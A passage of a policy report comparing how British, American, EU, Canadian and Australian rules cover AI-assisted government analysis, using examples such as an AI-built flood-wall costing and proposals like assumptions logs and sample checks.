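The heads of the civil service responded by asking Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to examine how departments checked their models. HM Treasury published the *Review of quality assurance*, known as the Macpherson Review, in 2013, and a manual for government analysts followed in 2015. The manual's current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

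It applies to all analysis that government uses to make decisions, whatever software produced it. Each project has a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst, an assurer who checks it, and an approver who confirms that the checks were adequate. One named person is accountable for each role. In a small project one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

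The assurer has to consider both *verification*, which tests whether the analysis works as designed, and *validation*, which tests whether it suits its purpose. For the flood wall, verification would catch a broken formula, and validation could reveal that the minister also needed a figure for the marsh. Checking should be proportionate to the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do.

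Analysts should also keep an *assumptions log*, a record of each assumption in an analysis, its source, its owner and its effect on the result. If the consultancy had filled one in for the flood wall, the entry for the discount rate might look like this:

| What the log should record | Flood wall's discount rate |
|---|---|
| The assumption | 3.5 per cent a year |
| Its effect | Ratio of 1.41, instead of 1.54 at the current 3 per cent |
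| Its reliability | Out of date since October 2026 |
| When somebody made it | November 2026 |
| Why | No reason on record |
| Who made it | AI assistant |
| Who signed it off | Nobody |

The last three rows would make most approvers stop. The log therefore suits AI-built analysis well, although the idea predates AI assistants. Its weakness is that analysts can only list the assumptions they have noticed. The log is also advisory, which in this manual means analysts must follow the advice or explain why they haven't.

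The 2025 edition has new advice on AI, which it treats as a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can easily see. It advises analysts to have specialists check the outputs, test the system on data not used to build it, and review it regularly. This advice suits a system that predicts which trainees will drop out, but it is less suited to an assistant that writes an ordinary spreadsheet, because the formulas are visible and only the reasons for them are missing. The general rules still apply to the spreadsheet, but the edition gives no advice on keeping the prompts that produced it.

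The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending for Parliament, wrote its *Framework to review models* (2022) for people who commission and check models. Reviewers using it look for a log of "both explicit and implicit assumptions", and consider whether the model's users have "selected favourable assumptions to ensure its outputs meet set expectations". The second check would catch a ministry that chose the £720 estimate for its training scheme because it was the highest. To find the most important assumptions, the framework suggests changing each one by 1 per cent or across its plausible range, but changing them only one at a time would miss the combination that makes the flood wall fail.

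### How well departments follow the rules for models

Nine years after the Macpherson Review, auditors found large gaps in what departments had published about their models. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 models that departments considered critical to their business. The auditors looked for public information about 75 of them and found none for 45. Only nine of 17 departments had published a list of their critical models since the review, and only four of those lists had been updated since January 2017.

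Departments had at least six definitions of a critical model, and no single body was responsible for making them follow the guidance. In the 12 cases that the auditors studied closely, a second analyst sometimes checked the work but was usually on the same team. In one department's accounts, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. Departments also tended to report a single best estimate, with little analysis of how wrong it could be.

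These findings predate ChatGPT and the new edition of the AQuA Book, so practice may have improved. The new edition advises departments to publish their lists at least once a year. In the energy department's training sessions, staff now practise on a sabotaged model, much like the planted-error test described earlier. Still, the findings show that a rule can cover a costing for years without anyone independent looking at it.

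### Britain's register of algorithms

Governments have also written rules specifically for AI and other algorithms. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government bodies to publish a description of certain tools. The mandatory rollout began in March 2024, and each organisation had to identify which of its tools were in scope (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

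The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Helping with a decision, as a costing for a minister does, can count as significant influence, but the policy excludes "an analytical model supporting broad government policy-making". Its examples of tools outside the scope include one that forecasts flood risk and another that turns written input into financial reports and charts. The AI-built model of the flood wall would therefore almost certainly need no record.

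The rules cover a tool that summarises consultation responses for officials, even if the summary only later informs policy. The government's Consult tool fits that description. Officials who occasionally use Copilot to summarise meetings don't need a record, but it is unclear whether an official who pastes 200 consultation responses into Copilot one afternoon would need one. The register is organised by tool, while a general-purpose assistant's hidden assumptions differ with every request.

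The dashboard that ranks two districts for health funding is another borderline case, and a department could reasonably argue either way. It could affect a decision about particular groups of people, which would put it in scope, but the examples of what to leave out include a model of "health indicators across populations".

*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that 125 records were public by spring 2026. By then, government departments, excluding their associated public bodies, had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. If they identified their tools correctly, that is good compliance with a narrow duty. Enforcement is fairly gentle. A department that seeks approval for major digital spending may have to explain how it will meet the duty, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) tells applicants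 that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection.

### The American "principal basis" test

The main American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, quotes the definition, under which AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators.

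This test could cover the flood wall, because a wall affects people's safety, but that would depend on how heavily the officials relied on the AI-made costing. OPM, the federal personnel office, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work, but that having a human reviewer isn't enough by itself.

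That standard is sensible, but the experiments on checking suggest that an agency could easily fall short of it without realizing. An official who reads a fluent explanation of the flood model may sincerely report having evaluated its reasoning without having noticed the discount rate.

The Veterans Affairs contract tool would have been hard to classify under the budget office's memorandum. Cancelling ceiling lift maintenance could affect patients' safety. The tool's verdict wasn't a principal basis for the decision if employees investigated each contract themselves, but it probably was if they mostly confirmed the list. The office issued the memorandum a few weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool, so no one had to decide at the time whether it applied.

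M-25-21 also exempts the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop AI applications for the agency. If a labour department classed an AI-made evaluation of its training scheme as applied research, the memorandum might not apply, even if officials used the result to decide the scheme's future.

Agencies must list each of their uses of AI every year, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them report common uses collectively, including first drafts of briefings, summaries of long reports, charts of data and computer code. Most of the products this report covers fall into these categories. An agency that drafts ten thousand briefings with AI can report the practice once, unless a particular use is high-impact. For uses they report individually, agencies describe the problem, the outputs and the data, but there is no field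 for prompts or assumptions.

Buying an ordinary word processor that happens to include AI suggestions would probably not trigger OMB's purchasing rules, according to its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the duties for high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Its article *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some had, including Veterans Affairs, while a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely and others had changed their classifications. The Energy Department moved two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The new label may well be right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal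 basis for a decision. But the agency that decides whether a use is high-impact also has to do the extra work if it is.

Even the simpler duty to publish a list of AI uses isn't always met on time. The Small Business Administration posted its first public inventory two months late, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Agencies also have more uses to track. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that agencies' use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

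### The European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, sorting job applicants and evaluating evidence in criminal investigations. Advising a minister on policy isn't on the list. A system that performs only a "preparatory task" for one of the listed assessments can also be exempt from the high-risk label, unless it profiles people.

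Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. European lawmakers therefore recognised the danger in tools that only inform decisions, but addressed it only for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

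Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This is broader than the American test, because a tool can assist an official without being the principal basis for the decision. But the directive applies to administrative decisions that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa. It could cover a summary that an immigration officer reads about one applicant, but would normally not cover a cost estimate that leads the minister to change the rules for every applicant.

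Applied to the same four products, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| AI-made product | UK ATRS | US high-impact rules | EU high-risk rules | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costing of a flood wall | No | Only if a principal basis | No | No |
| Dashboard ranking districts for funding | Unclear | Only if a principal basis and rights or safety are affected | No | Probably not |
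| Summary of consultation responses | Yes, if made with a dedicated tool | Probably not | No | No |
| Score for one person's benefit claim | Yes | Only if a principal basis | Yes | Yes |

The pattern follows from lawmakers' concerns. A person who is denied a benefit because of a faulty score needs an explanation and a way to appeal. No individual has the same claim when an estimate of a benefit's cost is flawed, although the estimate may affect every recipient.

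### Consultants and their prompts

Under the AQuA Book, a department that buys analysis from outsiders remains accountable for meeting the requirements and should understand the risks in that work. To understand the risks in an AI-built model, the department has to know that the consultant used AI.

Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in the corrected version of its welfare report, which gave Australia a reason to require earlier disclosure. The government's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI, but a clause binds a consultant only if department officials remember to put it in the contract before the work begins.

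Since February 2025, Australian agencies have separately been required to publish statements about their own use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Consultants' disclosures could have the same problems. A disclosure that the firm "used AI tools in preparing this report" would have satisfied many of Deloitte's critics, but readers still wouldn't know who chose the discount rate.

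Prompts would be more informative, but the rules do little to preserve them. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires organisations using a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A costing isn't high-risk, so that duty doesn't apply to it. General public records laws may cover prompts as they cover emails, but they are little help when a consultant uses a personal account, or when a ministry treats its minister's chatbot use as unofficial, as one in Germany did.

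### Britain's toolkit on hidden risks

The British government has described much of this problem in non-binding advice. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) grew out of the development of Assist, an AI tool for government communications staff. It is meant for teams introducing AI in an organisation and sorts the behavioural and organisational risks into six categories.

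In one of its invented scenarios, an analyst named Nithya has to write an urgent briefing on an unfamiliar policy. She copies an AI tool's answer into the document after a quick look for obvious errors, and colleagues begin to cite it before anyone finds out that it is wrong. In another, a researcher named Jordan already has a view and asks for findings that "demonstrate the positive impact of X on Y". The tool provides them, and decision-makers receive a summary that leaves out the opposing evidence.

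According to the toolkit, a human reviewer can't fix this without enough time, expertise and authority to challenge the output. Disclaimers and terms of use are weak protection too, because few people read them. These points agree well with the experiments on checking and on leading requests. But the scenarios are thought experiments, so they illustrate how such failures could happen but don't show how often they do.

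### Should the rules cover more?

The strongest argument against wider coverage is the amount of work it would create. Suppose a department has 5,000 staff who each produce two AI-assisted documents a week, and each document needs a transparency form that takes 15 minutes to fill in. The forms would take 2,500 hours a week, the time of about 68 full-time employees. Most would describe meeting notes and tidied-up emails. The American budget office considers it impracticable to report every use of off-the-shelf AI individually, and on these numbers it is right.

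Slow approval can also do harm. If a department takes three months to approve an assistant that could have found a mistake in a costing, the mistake may already have affected a decision. New duties would be hardest on small agencies. The Federation of American Scientists points out that agencies already have to build much of their own system for governing AI, and that those with little money may struggle to do it.

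More paperwork also wouldn't guarantee more scrutiny, because a form can record that a person reviewed an output without showing whether they could detect its errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person formally approves each result but can't realistically question it. In his research, people who received direct answers from a system came to rely on it more, and were then worse at spotting even obvious errors. He concludes that agencies should test whether their staff can still detect failures after using a tool for a long time.

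The argument for wider coverage is that the current rules depend little on how much harm a mistake can do. Britain requires a public record for a chatbot that directs people to the right web page, but not for an AI-built model that informs a decision on a £100 million wall. If the wall is rejected, the residents it would have protected can't appeal as a benefit claimant can, and they may never learn that an outdated discount rate counted against it.

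These arguments support improving the rules for analysis more than lengthening the registers of AI. The AQuA Book already covers the costing, and the Government Analysis Function could adapt it to AI assistants by telling analysts to keep their prompts and record which assumptions came from the assistant. This would add little work if the spreadsheet already has an assumptions log. The National Audit Office's findings suggest that getting departments to keep a log at all would be the larger problem.

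Checking only a sample would take less staff time. Britain's tax authority has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the organisation, including some of its critical models. If the department with 5,000 staff examined 50 of its 10,000 weekly documents for two hours each, it would spend 100 hours instead of 2,500. It could choose most of the 50 from costings and briefings for ministers, and the rest at random, so nobody could be sure of avoiding a check by calling a document routine.
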